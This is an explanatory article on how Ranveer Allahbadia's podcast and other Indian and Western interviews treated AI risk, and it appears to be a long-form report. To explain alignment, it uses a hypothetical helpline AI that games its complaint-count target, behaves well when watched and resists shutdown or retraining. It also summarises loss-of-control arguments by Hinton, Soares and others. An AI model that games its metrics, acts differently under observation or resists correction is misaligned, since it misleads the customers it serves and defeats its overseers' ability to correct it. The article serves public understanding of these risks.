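# Ranveer Allahbadia and AI risk on The Ranveer Show

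## Who is Ranveer Allahbadia, and how many people does his show reach?

Ranveer Allahbadia, born in Mumbai in 1993, is an Indian YouTuber, podcaster and entrepreneur who also goes by BeerBiceps, the name of his first channel. He hosts The Ranveer Show (TRS), a podcast of long interviews with separately numbered series in English and Hindi. Artificial intelligence is a minor subject on the show, but its discussions of AI reach far more people than a research paper or policy report usually does.

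### From fitness videos to long interviews

Allahbadia has an engineering degree and began posting on YouTube in 2015, with videos on bodybuilding and health. He later added fashion tips and self-improvement, and then podcasting. His guests have included the actors Arnold Schwarzenegger and Akshay Kumar, the cricketer Yuvraj Singh and India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. A March 2024 profile in Storyboard18, a site that covers media and marketing, listed the show's most popular topics as spirituality and religion, aliens and the supernatural, and science and technology.

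The show's topics can vary widely within a single month. The English episodes of August 2023 covered Sri Lanka's debts, astrology, stem cells, the film star Dulquer Salmaan and tantric practice, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Ranveer Show*. Most ran for between one and two and a half hours. The format has also varied. In September and October 2025, the English audio feed included documentaries and a video diary, each 26 to 37 minutes long, according to PodcastAI's *The Ranveer Show*.

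In March 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave Allahbadia the Disruptor of the Year prize at India's first National Creators Awards. Allahbadia had already interviewed several ministers in videos labelled as a collaboration with MyGov, the government's citizen engagement platform. The Wire reported that the idea came from MyGov, and that Allahbadia agreed after a government representative approached him and his business partner, Viraj Seth.

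### How an episode becomes clips

Allahbadia's company publishes many clips, which are short videos cut from long episodes and uploaded separately. An editor picks a passage that makes sense (or seems to) without the rest of the episode and gives it its own title and thumbnail. The Hindi clip channel uploaded 15.5 videos a week, averaging 7.7 minutes each, according to the tracking service vidIQ's *TRS Clips हिंदी* (2025). The main Hindi channel uploaded three videos a week, averaging 55 minutes, according to vidIQ's *Ranveer Allahbadia YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). That is about five clips for every new video on the main channel.

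People who follow neither channel can still come across a clip. Social media algorithms put engagement ahead of follower count, according to a note on clipping by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, so a clip that holds attention can reach strangers. Outsiders also make clips. Paid editors now produce many of them and often design them to look like the work of fans, according to TheWrap's *Clipping Viral Social Videos Has Become Big Business*. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) describes editors who upload dozens of the same clips to several platforms in the hope that one takes off. These sources describe the trade in general, with mostly American examples, and don't establish who cuts Allahbadia's clips.

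A clip can leave out most of an episode. In August 2024, S. Somanath, then chairman of the Indian space agency ISRO, was the guest on TRS 435 in the English series. Based on the timestamps in the show notes, the chapter on artificial intelligence and robotics takes up about nine of the episode's 104 minutes, slightly more than the chapter on aliens. The average video on the English clip channel lasted 8.6 minutes, according to vidIQ's *TRS Clips Estadísticas del canal de YouTube* (2025), so the whole AI discussion would fit in one ordinary clip.

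TRS 508 in the Hindi series, a June 2026 interview about household finance, has an even shorter passage. The notes in BeerBiceps' *The Ranveer Show हिंदी* mark three and a half minutes on AI and job losses, just before a chapter on the mindsets of rich and poor. The notes do not record whether anyone turned either passage into a clip. If someone did, a viewer could hear the guest's claim without the definition that came before it or the doubt that came twenty minutes later.

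### What the counts measure

Most of the channels have dated subscriber counts, but the dates differ. Only Storyboard18's figures, from March 2024, cover the whole group at once. The most recent count for the main English channel comes from CreatorDB's *Beerbiceps* (2026), and the most recent for a Hindi highlights channel comes from vidIQ's *Best Of TRS हिंदी*.

| Channel | Subscribers, March 2024 | Later count | Source of later count |
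|---|---|---|---|
| BeerBiceps (English) | 7 million | 8.24 million, 19 August 2026 | CreatorDB |
| Ranveer Allahbadia (Hindi) | 7.31 million | 10.4 million, 17 June 2025 | vidIQ |
| TRS Clips (English) | 1.69 million | 2.07 million, 10 March 2025 | vidIQ |
| TRS Clips Hindi | 1.72 million | 2.24 million, 9 July 2025 | vidIQ |
| Best of TRS Hindi | 1.61 million | 1.67 million, 2025 | vidIQ |

The clip channel *TRS Clips* had 2.27 million subscribers in April 2026 and promised clips in both languages, according to a copy of its profile on yt2009, a mirror of YouTube. Judging by the subscriber count, this is probably the old Hindi clip channel under a new name.

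Adding up the rows would count many people more than once, since a fan may well follow three or four of these channels. A subscription is also weak evidence that somebody watches. In a question-and-answer item on its blog, YouTube (2024) told creators not to worry much about subscribers and pointed them to unique viewers per month and to new and returning viewers. Only channel owners can see those figures, but the public totals suggest that subscriber counts don't track views closely. Best of TRS Hindi had 1.22 billion views, roughly 730 per subscriber, while the Hindi clip channel had fewer than 200 per subscriber.

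Views per video are more informative, with some care. The main Hindi channel's 4.29 billion views, spread over 4,190 videos, come to about a million each. On the Hindi clip channel the same sum gives about 116,000. So on the show's own channels the typical clip draws a much smaller audience than the typical video on the main channel, and any wider reach that clips have must come from a few that spread or from copies on other platforms. (The main channel's 4,190 videos cannot all be long interviews. At three a week they would have taken almost 27 years to make, and the channel dates from 2017.)

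View counts vary widely between episodes. On 3 March 2025, a page on Invidious, another YouTube mirror, listed 55 videos from the main Hindi channel with between 150,000 and 6 million views each and a median of 1.4 million. Only a few of the entries had titles, and none of those was about AI.

No comparable figure is available for the AI episodes, because the trackers count whole channels and the show notes don't include views. There is no dated view count for TRS 435, TRS 508 or TRS 483 (85 minutes on AI with the coach Ansh Mehra, from March 2026), or for any clip about AI. The most watched video on that list has forty times the views of the least watched, so an average would be a poor guess at the audience for any one video. The Hindi channel's ten million subscribers would be an even worse guess at the audience for TRS 483.

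### The business around the show

Allahbadia's company, BeerBiceps Media World, advertises TRS as "India's Biggest Podcast", but at least one other host is a contender for that title. *He started a podcast to meet billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Raj Shamani, a younger Indian host, has overtaken Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett on YouTube.

Besides the podcast, Allahbadia has several other ventures. He co-founded Monk Entertainment, an agency that manages influencers and runs digital marketing. He also co-founded Level SuperMind, a meditation and wellness app, and BeerBiceps SkillHouse, which sells courses in content creation, video editing and digital branding. The show notes advertise the app and the courses heavily. In May 2025, the notes to *KK Create X BeerBiceps Podcast*, an episode about YouTube's algorithm, linked to SkillHouse's course on YouTube.

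The notes to TRS 483, in the listing headed The Ranveer Show's *Kevin Pietersen X BeerBiceps* (2026), also open with a link to SkillHouse, before any mention of AI. The episode's title begins with an instruction in Hindi to multiply your income. The link is weak evidence of why the show chose the topic, because it also heads the notes to an episode on Jain monks released two days later. Still, a company that sells courses in employable skills has a commercial reason to welcome career talk (discussion of AI as a matter of keeping a job, choosing skills or working faster), but no such reason to book a guest on the technical problem of controlling AI.

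According to Storyboard18's review of 2025's podcasts, Allahbadia made a crude sexual remark on India's Got Latent, a YouTube comedy show, in February 2025, and the Supreme Court protected him from arrest but temporarily restricted what he could upload. By 3 March his Hindi channel had gone three weeks without a new video. Later orders let him resume, and in May he celebrated ten million subscribers in a video covered in NDTV's *Ranveer Allahbadia Reveals Diamond Play Button After Hitting 10 Million YouTube Subscribers* (2025). Some of the damage to his standing may have lasted. His Instagram following fell from 4.5 million in February 2025, according to Qoruz's *Beer Biceps*, to 4.2 million in August 2026, according to CreatorDB, and he was still facing criticism and trolling that December, according to Patrika's *‘सिर्फ शरीर नहीं, आत्मा भी शुद्ध करनी थी’* (2026).

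### Four dangers that go by one name

People who call AI dangerous can mean quite different things, and a podcast conversation can slide between them in a minute.

Job loss is the most familiar AI risk. An employer uses AI for work that people used to do, and the system does exactly what the employer wanted. The harm falls on the worker, which is why discussions of job loss so easily turn to careers.

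Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as fraud, faked videos or attacks on computer networks. Here too the system works as its user directs, and the harm comes from what the user wants to do.

Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments control the strongest AI systems and gain power over everyone else. In India, people often discuss it as a question of whether the country should build its own models or depend on American and Chinese ones.

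Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen even if nobody meant any harm. The worry grows as systems become more capable, so it usually comes up with two terms for future AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly every field.

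These dangers can worsen one another, but they need different remedies. Retraining programmers does nothing about a system that its makers cannot stop. Making a system perfectly obedient would not protect anyone's job, and it would make the system more useful to a fraudster or a dictator.

### What alignment means

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. It is most directly related to the risk of losing control of AI.

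Suppose a mobile phone company wants happier customers and puts an AI system on its helpline. Happiness is hard to measure, so the engineers train the system to reduce something they can count, the number of complaints still open at the end of the day. They let it handle many calls, score the results, and adjust it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely, whether or not it made customers happier.

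For a while the target and the wish agree, because correcting a wrong bill closes the complaint and pleases the customer. But a complaint also closes when the customer gives up. A crude system with a dozen stock replies has few ways to exploit this. A more capable one can ask for yet another document, send people to a form that expires, or mark a case as solved and open a new one the next morning. If such tactics bring the number down, training strengthens them. This can happen without any ill will if the target is flawed and the system is skilled enough to meet it.

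The system then gets harder to correct. The managers judge it by the complaint count, which looks excellent. If they discover one trick and penalise it, training may remove it or produce a version they don't notice. The company may also have dismissed the staff who used to answer the phones, making it expensive to switch the system off.

If a far more capable system could work out that a shutdown or retraining would leave complaints open, the same target would give it a reason to prevent either one, for instance by behaving well whenever the engineers were checking. The badly chosen target would then have led to a loss of control. Researchers disagree about how likely this last step is. But an explanation of alignment has to include at least the gap between what people measure and what they want, and a guest who only warns that machines will take over leaves that out.

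## What did his guests say about AI's dangers, and did they explain alignment?

The guests talked mostly about lost jobs and foreign companies gaining power over India, with a few remarks on misuse. The show's episode summaries and show notes contain no explanation of why an AI system might pursue the wrong aim. One guest, Rajiv Malhotra, had come fairly close to explaining this in an earlier interview elsewhere.

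The show's website summarizes two English episodes from early 2023 in posts that condense each conversation into edited quotations, usually without naming the speaker. The other episodes have only show notes, whose timestamps give each chapter's subject and length but not what anyone said in it, so a chapter called "Future of AI" may or may not include a careful account of alignment.

### Malhotra and the new East India Company

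Malhotra, an Indian-American author and activist who once studied computer science, made the most developed argument about AI in either summary. He appeared on TRS 288, probably in March 2023, judging by the dates of later episodes.

In BeerBiceps' summary of that episode, *A Cyber World War Is Coming*, Malhotra's argument starts with the industrial revolution. Britain mechanised its factories first, which let it compete with any other manufacturing society, and Indians became labour and a market for its goods. Malhotra expects AI to repeat the pattern. He says it will wipe out many jobs, and the winner of what he describes as a race between the United States and China will take over other countries' economies. He says this colonisation "will start by 2030", with companies like Google playing the part of the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India.

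His remedy is for India to build its own platforms, as China did, and to catch up in strategic research. He wants industrialists to fund start-ups at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's best-known engineering colleges, and the founders to keep ownership instead of selling to Americans.

The summary doesn't explain how having better AI would let someone colonise others. Malhotra had already explained this around the time of his 2021 book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power*, which describes five "battlegrounds": jobs, world domination, human agency, the self and India. In an interview posted on his website, he says that foreign platforms collect data on what Indians like, whom they follow and what provokes them. Machine learning turns the data into models that predict how a person or a community will react. Whoever owns the models can show people material that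 pushes them in a chosen direction or sets one group against another, as the East India Company did. The data also improve the foreign companies' algorithms, and Malhotra estimates that India is already 10 to 15 years behind.

Malhotra compares data to medicinal plants. If a drug company isolates a molecule from a plant that a community has long used as medicine, the community can claim a share of the proceeds. He thinks data are a raw material for algorithms in the same way, and asks why India gives its data away.

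The colonial comparison is strongest as a point about dependence. A country that gets its search engine, phone software and AI from abroad has little leverage if the suppliers raise prices or withdraw. The comparison to conquest is weaker, since Google, unlike the East India Company, has no army and doesn't collect taxes. The summary also gives no reason for the date of 2030. The remedies wouldn't save the jobs Malhotra expects AI to destroy, because an Indian-owned system can replace a clerk in Pune as easily as an American one can.

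He talks mainly about concentration of power, and connects job loss to it. In his account, AI is useful for colonising because it does exactly what its owners want.

### From creative work to emergency savings

The other summary covers an interview with Abhijit Chavda, whom the show introduces as a theoretical physicist, a technologist and a researcher in history and geopolitics. BeerBiceps' *Abhijit Chavda UNFILTERED*, dated 29 April 2023, presents a more optimistic view of AI than Malhotra's. It describes AI as "a boon" that will speed up the search for new drugs, including antibiotics for resistant microbes, but also includes the prediction that many creative professions "would be replaced" by the end of the decade.

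The only mechanism given is that a system with more data learns more and produces better output. That may explain why AI gets better at drawing, but not why a publisher would dismiss its illustrators instead of asking them for twice as many pictures. The closest thing to a remedy is a line in the introduction about the importance of keeping up with new knowledge.

Later episodes treated AI and work as a matter of personal finance. On TRS 508, in June 2026, the financial adviser Sanjay Kathuria's short chapter on AI had a title declaring job losses "inevitable", according to BeerBiceps' show notes. The chapter just before it was about financial shields for the middle class, and the notes recommend building a "War Chest" to protect one's family. The advice fits the title. If nobody can prevent the losses, saving money is a sensible response, and there is little point in asking what employers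 or the government might do. (An editor may have written the title, so it is weak evidence of how certain Kathuria was.)

The same month, the business coach and investor Basesh Gala made predictions about the future of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) in the age of AI. TCS is a huge Indian IT company, so its fate would matter to many engineers and their families. The notes don't record whether Gala expects it to shrink. He also named nine growth industries, ranging from farming and caregiving to digital creation and "God-related businesses".

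The notes for *Every Student Must Watch*, an earlier episode on The Ranveer Show हिंदी with the doctor, entrepreneur and investor Ritesh Malik, list the question of whether AI will replace humans and an eight-minute chapter on why people need to understand AI. Malik returned in July 2023 for an episode with a title about a dangerous future, but the title doesn't establish which danger he meant, if any. Ansh Mehra's episode, the longest of the group on AI, had a title about multiplying one's income.

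The material on jobs is mostly career talk. A listener could act on some of it by saving money, learning to use AI or choosing a different trade. Malhotra, the exception, wanted India to change its industrial policy.

### Can anyone check the job forecasts?

Employment figures from 2025 and 2026 cannot settle these forecasts. "Many" is too vague to test, Malhotra sets a date for colonisation but not for the job losses, and the forecast about creative professions still has more than three years to run. AI has become far more capable since April 2023, which makes that last forecast more plausible, but AI's ability to do a task doesn't show that employers have cut jobs.

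A fair test would need a named occupation, a starting headcount, a deadline and some way to separate AI's effects from other causes. An Indian IT company might hire fewer graduates because AI writes the code, or because its American clients are spending less. Creative work is even harder to measure because so much of it is freelance. If an illustrator loses half her commissions, a survey that counts only people in work would miss the loss because she is still working.

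The word "replaced" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the profession disappears, that it employs fewer people, or that the same people do different work for less money. The summary doesn't distinguish between these, though the difference would matter to a student choosing a course.

### Robot dogs and chatbots that seem self-aware

Under the heading "Dark Side Of AI", BeerBiceps' summary of the Chavda interview puts three worries side by side.

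One warning concerns robot dogs, which have limited intelligence but which somebody could program and use "as a terminator". This is an example of misuse, because a person writes the code and the robot carries it out. A listener may well hear a warning about loss of control, though, because the word "terminator" comes from films about machines that turn on humanity. The general warning about an "evil person" who gets hold of AI is also about misuse, but it comes without a remedy or an example of what such a person might do.

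The third worry is that AI sometimes answers as if it were self-aware. The sober explanation given is that people "gaslighted the AI" with the right questions, and it responded with human-sounding faults. A chatbot that has learned from human writing can speak convincingly about its feelings whether or not it has any. Knowing whether it did would reveal little about whether people could control it, because a system with no inner life could still resist correction if its training had rewarded that behaviour, and a conscious one might obey perfectly.

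People learn the least about the danger from the example most likely to alarm them. To use it to illustrate loss of control, a guest would have had to explain what the system was trying to achieve and why its makers couldn't stop it.

### Who was speaking, and did anybody check?

The Chavda summary often leaves it unclear whether a remark is his or Allahbadia's. For instance, it doesn't name the speaker of a quotation proposing the cricketer M.S. Dhoni as prime minister. The proposal is probably Chavda's, because the introduction credits him with suggesting "Mahindra", most likely a misspelling of Dhoni's first name, Mahendra.

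The remarks on AI have the same problem. An unnamed speaker in the summary is eager to know how AI works and compares himself to a child who wants to explore, which sounds more like the host than the invited expert. The forecast about creative professions is probably Chavda's, since it appears among other explanations of AI.

Allahbadia's own voice is easier to identify in the introductions, where he mainly praises his guests. He presents Malhotra as a renowned computer scientist who has spent fifty years in the United States studying subjects that include AI. Malhotra says he studied AI as a student nearly fifty years ago, "set it aside" for the humanities and social sciences, and returned to it about five years before the interview on his website. The introduction therefore suggests a much longer career in the field than Malhotra claims. In the notes to Malik's episode, Allahbadia calls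 his guest so knowledgeable that he takes mentorship from him, which is a friendly reason to invite someone but unlikely to lead to hard questions.

Worse, under the heading "Truth About Covid Vaccine", the Chavda summary quotes the claim that the Covid vaccines used abroad killed more people than the virus did. This is false. Covid killed millions of people, deaths caused by the vaccines were very rare, and vaccination prevented far more deaths than it caused. The post has no correction or warning.

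Somebody condensed the interview after the recording, kept the vaccine claim and put it under a heading describing it as the truth, so it was not just a slip in a live conversation. The passages on AI are no better edited. They include "neutral network" for "neural network", and a line that AI is all about data and "static", presumably statistics. One error about vaccines does not make Chavda wrong about AI, but it means a claim's appearance on the show's website is no evidence that anyone checked it.

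### Ministers, a rocket scientist and a geneticist

Several prominent guests discussed AI in short chapters of episodes on other subjects. The first four rows below come from My Podcast Data's copy of the English show notes, and the last comes from BeerBiceps' Hindi notes.

| Guest | Date | Subject of the chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhijit Iyer-Mitra, commentator on geopolitics | 8 June 2023 | The future of AI | 4 minutes |
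| S. Jaishankar, foreign minister | 16 June 2023 | The role of AI | Just under 3 minutes |
| Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state for skills | 24 June 2023 | AI, and why it "wasn't introduced in India" | Nearly 8 minutes, in two chapters |
| S. Somanath, ISRO chairman | 22 August 2024 | AI and robotics | 9 minutes |
| Niraj Rai, geneticist | 22 May 2026 | AI and genetic engineering | Just under 3 minutes |

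The notes do not record a danger, a mechanism or a remedy for any of these chapters, so none of them belongs under one of the four dangers. Jaishankar's AI chapter came just before one on quantum computing, and the episode description places both technologies within geopolitics. Chandrasekhar's two chapters were separated by one on how young engineers can help the government. Somanath went from asteroids to AI and then to space warfare. Judging only by the running order, AI came up in these interviews as one of several technologies that a strong country ought to have.

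Three of the chapters date from the same seventeen days in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Allahbadia was evidently interested in AI at the time, and he could have asked either of the two ministers he interviewed what the government would do if a company built a system it could not control. Jaishankar spent under three minutes on the subject, so he would have had little time to answer.

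TRS 499, *How Humans Evolved From Ancient Fish & Where Are We Heading Next?*, with the neurologist Sid Warrier, is sometimes relevant to discussions of humanity's future but is poor evidence about AI. Its notes include a six-minute chapter on future brains and the digital world but never mention AI. The rest of the episode covers subjects such as the reptilian brain, human hands and the dissolution of the ego.

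### How close did anyone come to explaining alignment?

Chavda's summary briefly explains how AI works. People built neural networks to imitate the brain and supply them with data, and the networks learn the pattern and make statistical predictions. According to the summary, the main difference between versions of ChatGPT is how much data they learned from.

That leaves out the part of training relevant to alignment. After ChatGPT's underlying model had learned from a great deal of text, people rated its answers, and further training pushed it towards the kind they preferred. Raters can prefer an answer because it is correct, or because it is confident, flattering and well written. A system trained on their preferences may learn to sound right when it is wrong. A guest could have used this example to explain, in a minute, the gap between what engineers measure and what they want, since many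 of the show's listeners had probably tried ChatGPT.

Malhotra came closer to explaining alignment in the interview on his website, though the summary of TRS 288 doesn't include what he said there. He compares training an algorithm to bringing up a child, who learns from school, friends and the media as well as from parents. He argues that nobody can set out the logic behind the algorithm's decisions, because it has learned from so many examples and keeps changing as new data arrive. The claim about constant change is too sweeping, since many systems stay fixed between updates. But his main point is sound, and it matters for alignment because engineers who cannot read a system's reasons will struggle to tell whether it has learned the aim they intended.

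Malhotra asks who is legally liable if a driverless car has to choose whom to hit, or if an algorithm hires one applicant over another. The hiring example was one step short of explaining alignment. Suppose an employer wants good workers and trains a system on its managers' past hires. The system learns to pick applicants those managers would have liked, who may not be good workers. It has the wrong goal even though nobody intended harm, and its scores look excellent because the test uses the managers' past choices.

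His complaint about social media also comes close to the alignment problem. He describes companies that profit by "hacking" people's desires, until users live a kind of fake life. In this story the system serves the company's aims rather than the users', so the fault lies in what the business wants. It does not prepare a listener for the case where the company also fails to get what it wanted.

Malhotra argues that artificial general intelligence is closer than many people think and that AI will approach it step by step. He then puts the subject aside because he is more concerned about near-term systems that companies no longer share openly. That choice is defensible, but it means that the guest with the most to offer on how AI systems learn had little interest in what happens when a very capable one learns the wrong thing.

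No other guest in the available listings was an obvious person to explain alignment. My Podcast Data lists 49 episodes, nearly all from mid-2023 and mid-2024. Four of them include a chapter on AI, but none of the 49 has an alignment researcher as a guest. The Hindi listing for May and June 2026 has no alignment researcher either, though AI came up in episodes with a financial adviser, a business coach and a geneticist.

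## How do his AI episodes compare with other Indian media and with Western interviews?

Like The Ranveer Show, other popular Indian programmes mostly discussed AI in terms of work and national ambition, but a few explored loss of control in more depth. The Diary of a CEO, a British podcast that also seeks a mass audience, spent far more time on loss of control, though it played up fears about jobs just as eagerly.

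A comparison has to ask the same questions about every programme: who speaks, which danger they name, how they think it would come about and what they would do about it. Two of the Diary interviews have full transcripts, but most of the Indian programmes have only show notes or news reports, which could easily leave out a good explanation. A missing account of how a danger would come about therefore counts less against the Indian guests.

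### What audiences could hear in 2023

The fairest comparison for the Malhotra and Chavda episodes is a June 2023 interview with Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's experimental arm. Like Malhotra and Chavda, he was a commentator on AI rather than an alignment researcher.

In *The Diary of a CEO* episode "Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!", Gawdat describes a room of robotic arms that tried to pick up children's toys. Nobody had programmed the movements. One Friday, after many failures, an arm picked up a yellow ball, and by Monday every arm could do it. He explains that engineers used to solve a problem and then tell the computer how, but now they let the machine try things and keep whatever works. He also cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's worry that people have no way to make sure an AI has their interests in mind.

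Gawdat argues that people can regulate AI only until it is smarter than they are, after which it would be like regulating an angry teenager. He doesn't expect companies to stop before then, because each assumes its rivals would carry on. When the host, Steven Bartlett, says many people think they could just pull the plug, Gawdat answers "Never". He says computer scientists always promised to solve the control problem later, and he finds it hard to believe that anyone could control machines a billion times smarter than people.

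Even so, Gawdat puts the chance of killer robots hunting people at zero, because he thinks people would turn such weapons on one another first. He can imagine AI killing without being directed by people in two ways: it might remove oxygen from the air because oxygen rusts its circuits, or clear people out of New York to make room for data centres. The oxygen example illustrates alignment well, since the system does terrible harm while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. But Gawdat rates both at zero too, at least for the next fifty years, because he thinks disasters caused by people are more likely. That would make the other two less likely but not impossible.

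Gawdat hopes that AI will pick up good values if enough people treat it well, as a child does from good parents. Malhotra had also compared training an AI to raising a child, but drew the sounder lesson that engineers cannot tell why the system does what it does. Being polite to chatbots is a weak safeguard, because developers choose a model's training data and which answers to reward.

The Indian show was more careful about AI sentience. Gawdat calls AI sentient "in every possible way", whereas the Chavda summary attributes a chatbot's apparent self-awareness to leading questions.

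Indian audiences could find the extinction argument elsewhere that spring. In March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. *Living in the Future*, a column in *Open* magazine, reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to go further and shut the work down. He predicted that superhuman AI, built under anything like current conditions, would kill everyone on Earth.

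The Hindi policy podcast Puliyabaazi invited the technologist Nilesh Trivedi to discuss dangers "beyond the fear around singularity", the point at which AI outruns human understanding. The episode's reading list nevertheless includes the pause letter, along with April 2023 articles on chatbot security and on consent to the use of algorithms. It also links to the research paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Listeners who read English can therefore go directly from the episode to the original debate.

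### How Hinton and Soares explain loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave The Diary of a CEO a much fuller account of AI risk in June 2025. In the transcript, Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he first distinguishes the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI becoming smarter than people and deciding it doesn't need them. He says misuse accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones.

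His argument for taking the other danger seriously starts with how machines share knowledge. Two copies of a neural network can study different parts of the internet and then average the strengths of their connections, so each gains what the other learned. He estimates that people exchange perhaps ten bits of information a second when they talk, while the copies can exchange trillions. He therefore expects AI to overtake people, probably within 10 to 20 years.

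Hinton sees no point in guessing how an AI system much smarter than people might get rid of them, because it would have so many ways to do it. People would be safe only if it never wanted to. He compares today's AI to a tiger cub, which is cuddly now but will be able to kill its owner in seconds once it grows up. The only example he gives of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, and that control took a lot of evolution to produce.

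Hinton says much less about why a system would end up with the wrong goal. His best example is in another part of the interview, where he complains that YouTube and Facebook show people more and more extreme material because it gets clicks. A system that learns to maximise clicks may learn to make people indignant, much as the helpline system learned to wear customers down. Hinton uses the example to criticise the profit motive, as Malhotra did. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, explained only part of the alignment problem in an hour and a half, so it would be unfair to expect a complete account from a financial adviser on The Ranveer Show.

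Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, appeared on a specialist podcast in September 2025 to discuss the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the notes to Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he argues that current systems are "grown not crafted". Developers set up a training process and get a system whose workings they didn't design, which makes it hard to predict or control.

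With most technology, engineers can learn from failures and try again. Soares argues that they couldn't with superintelligence, presumably because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Soares's episode has nearly 11 minutes on lessons from computer security alone, more than the ISRO chairman's whole chapter on AI and robotics on The Ranveer Show. None of the chapter titles in Soares's episode mentions jobs.

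On Clearer Thinking, another podcast, he said superhuman AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like today's methods and understanding.

### Western shows sell fear about jobs too

Hinton's interview opens with a trailer that begins with a question about career prospects. He answers, "Train to be a plumber," because he thinks machines will take a long time to match people at physical work. The episode description refers to a "real 20% chance" of human extinction, but in the interview he says 10 to 20% and calls it a gut feeling.

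Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks who now works on AI safety, appeared on the show in December 2025 under a title that played on fears about jobs. Even specialist podcasts use such titles. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which had interviewed Soares, released *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*.

Bartlett has a business interest similar to Allahbadia's. Partway through the Hinton interview, he advertises Stan Store, a company he has invested in that helps people sell online courses and coaching. Such an interest evidently doesn't necessarily stop a host from spending an hour on human extinction.

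The Diary episode also explains job loss better than the notes to the Ranveer episodes do. Hinton's niece answers letters of complaint for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes but takes five with a chatbot, so the service needs a fifth as many people to answer the same number of letters. Hinton says healthcare is different because if doctors became five times as efficient, patients would take five times as much care. Chavda's forecast about creative work left out whether demand for it would grow.

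### Indian programmes since 2025

Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the brokerage Zerodha, interviewed Elon Musk on his podcast, People by WTF, in November 2025. ThePrint's *5 explosive predictions that Elon Musk made on Nikhil Kamath's podcast* lists first that work will become optional, then that energy will become the new currency. Musk also warned that AI could "go crazy if lied to" and said its development should rest on "truth, beauty, and curiosity". As reported, he came closer to discussing loss of control than most of The Ranveer Show's material does, but he didn't explain how it would happen.

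Three months later Kamath interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The introduction to the transcript, People by WTF (2026), lists safety, alignment, "constitutions" and India's opportunities among the subjects. A constitution here is a document of principles that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. So a popular Indian podcast has discussed alignment, with a guest whose company works on it and also sells AI.

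Publicity for Nikhil Kamath's interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei concentrated on Amodei's comparison of AI to a tsunami. TelecomLive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning* quotes him saying that people explain it away as "a trick of the light". The Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026) also leads with the tsunami, then turns to economic change and cures for disease. Amodei shares Malhotra's worry about concentrated power, and told Kamath that a small group of leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's future.

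Raj Shamani has discussed AGI, automation and India's place in AI on his show, Figuring Out, with Srikanth Velamakanni, co-founder of the analytics company Fractal. The notes for his episode with the technology journalist Rajiv Makhni link to AI products from the chipmaker AMD, though this doesn't prove that AMD paid for anything.

Sataua reports that Shamani's team builds each conversation around a problem viewers want solved, and uses AI to study their interests and choose topics. If viewers worry about their income, that method would tend to produce episodes about careers. It would be less likely to produce episodes about a danger most viewers have never heard of.

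Indian journalists have covered jobs in more depth. In Newslaundry's *AI's 'magical' future*, from April 2026, the economist and journalist Vivek Kaul says new technologies usually destroy jobs first and create others later, but not for the same people. He doesn't know whether AI will create new jobs at all. If it doesn't, workers who lose their wages will also stop spending and paying income tax, so the damage will spread to shops and public services. This complicates The Ranveer Show's advice to build a war chest of savings. That makes sense for one family, but if millions cut their spending to do it, other people lose income.

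The investor Saurabh Mukherjea was more certain. On another podcast, reported in Business Today's *AI is coming for 40 million Indian middle-class jobs* (2025), he says AI will do any repetitive work more cheaply, including coding, insurance underwriting and his own field of equity research. He has turned to writing books and speaking at global forums, which isn't a realistic option for most insurance clerks. He thinks AI may ease labour shortages in Europe and Japan but will hit India much harder. The report gives no method for the figure of 40 million.

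### Kapoor's case against the superintelligence story

Some Indian programmes deliberately play down loss of control. In July 2025 the think tank Carnegie India interviewed Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, for its podcast. He regards AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and expects it to change industries over decades as companies and governments adapt, noting that radiologists are still in demand.

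*Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025) raises two objections to AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AGI leads to catastrophe. The first is that current systems are not technically on course for general intelligence, though AI's progress since then has weakened this objection considerably. The second is that even a very capable system has no power in the world until people and institutions give it some.

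This second point is more durable, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Bartlett told Hinton that he had watched an AI agent order drinks to his studio using his address and credit card details. He gave it that power because it was convenient. If companies give agents similar power over their payrolls and computer networks, each decision may look sensible, but together they may be hard to reverse.

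B. Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, makes a similar argument in Warrier's *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (2026). He sees no "clean path" from AI development to extermination, because people would have to make a long series of decisions first. He still wants safeguards on those decisions, with governments setting liability rules and companies building technical controls.

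By September 2026 the Indian press was taking loss of control seriously. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, and Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had all backed a slowdown. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue that the AI bosses may be trying to fool the public and that AI could still kill everyone. ThePrint had also profiled Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru who went on hunger strike against superintelligence.

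| Speaker and programme | Danger | How it would happen | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
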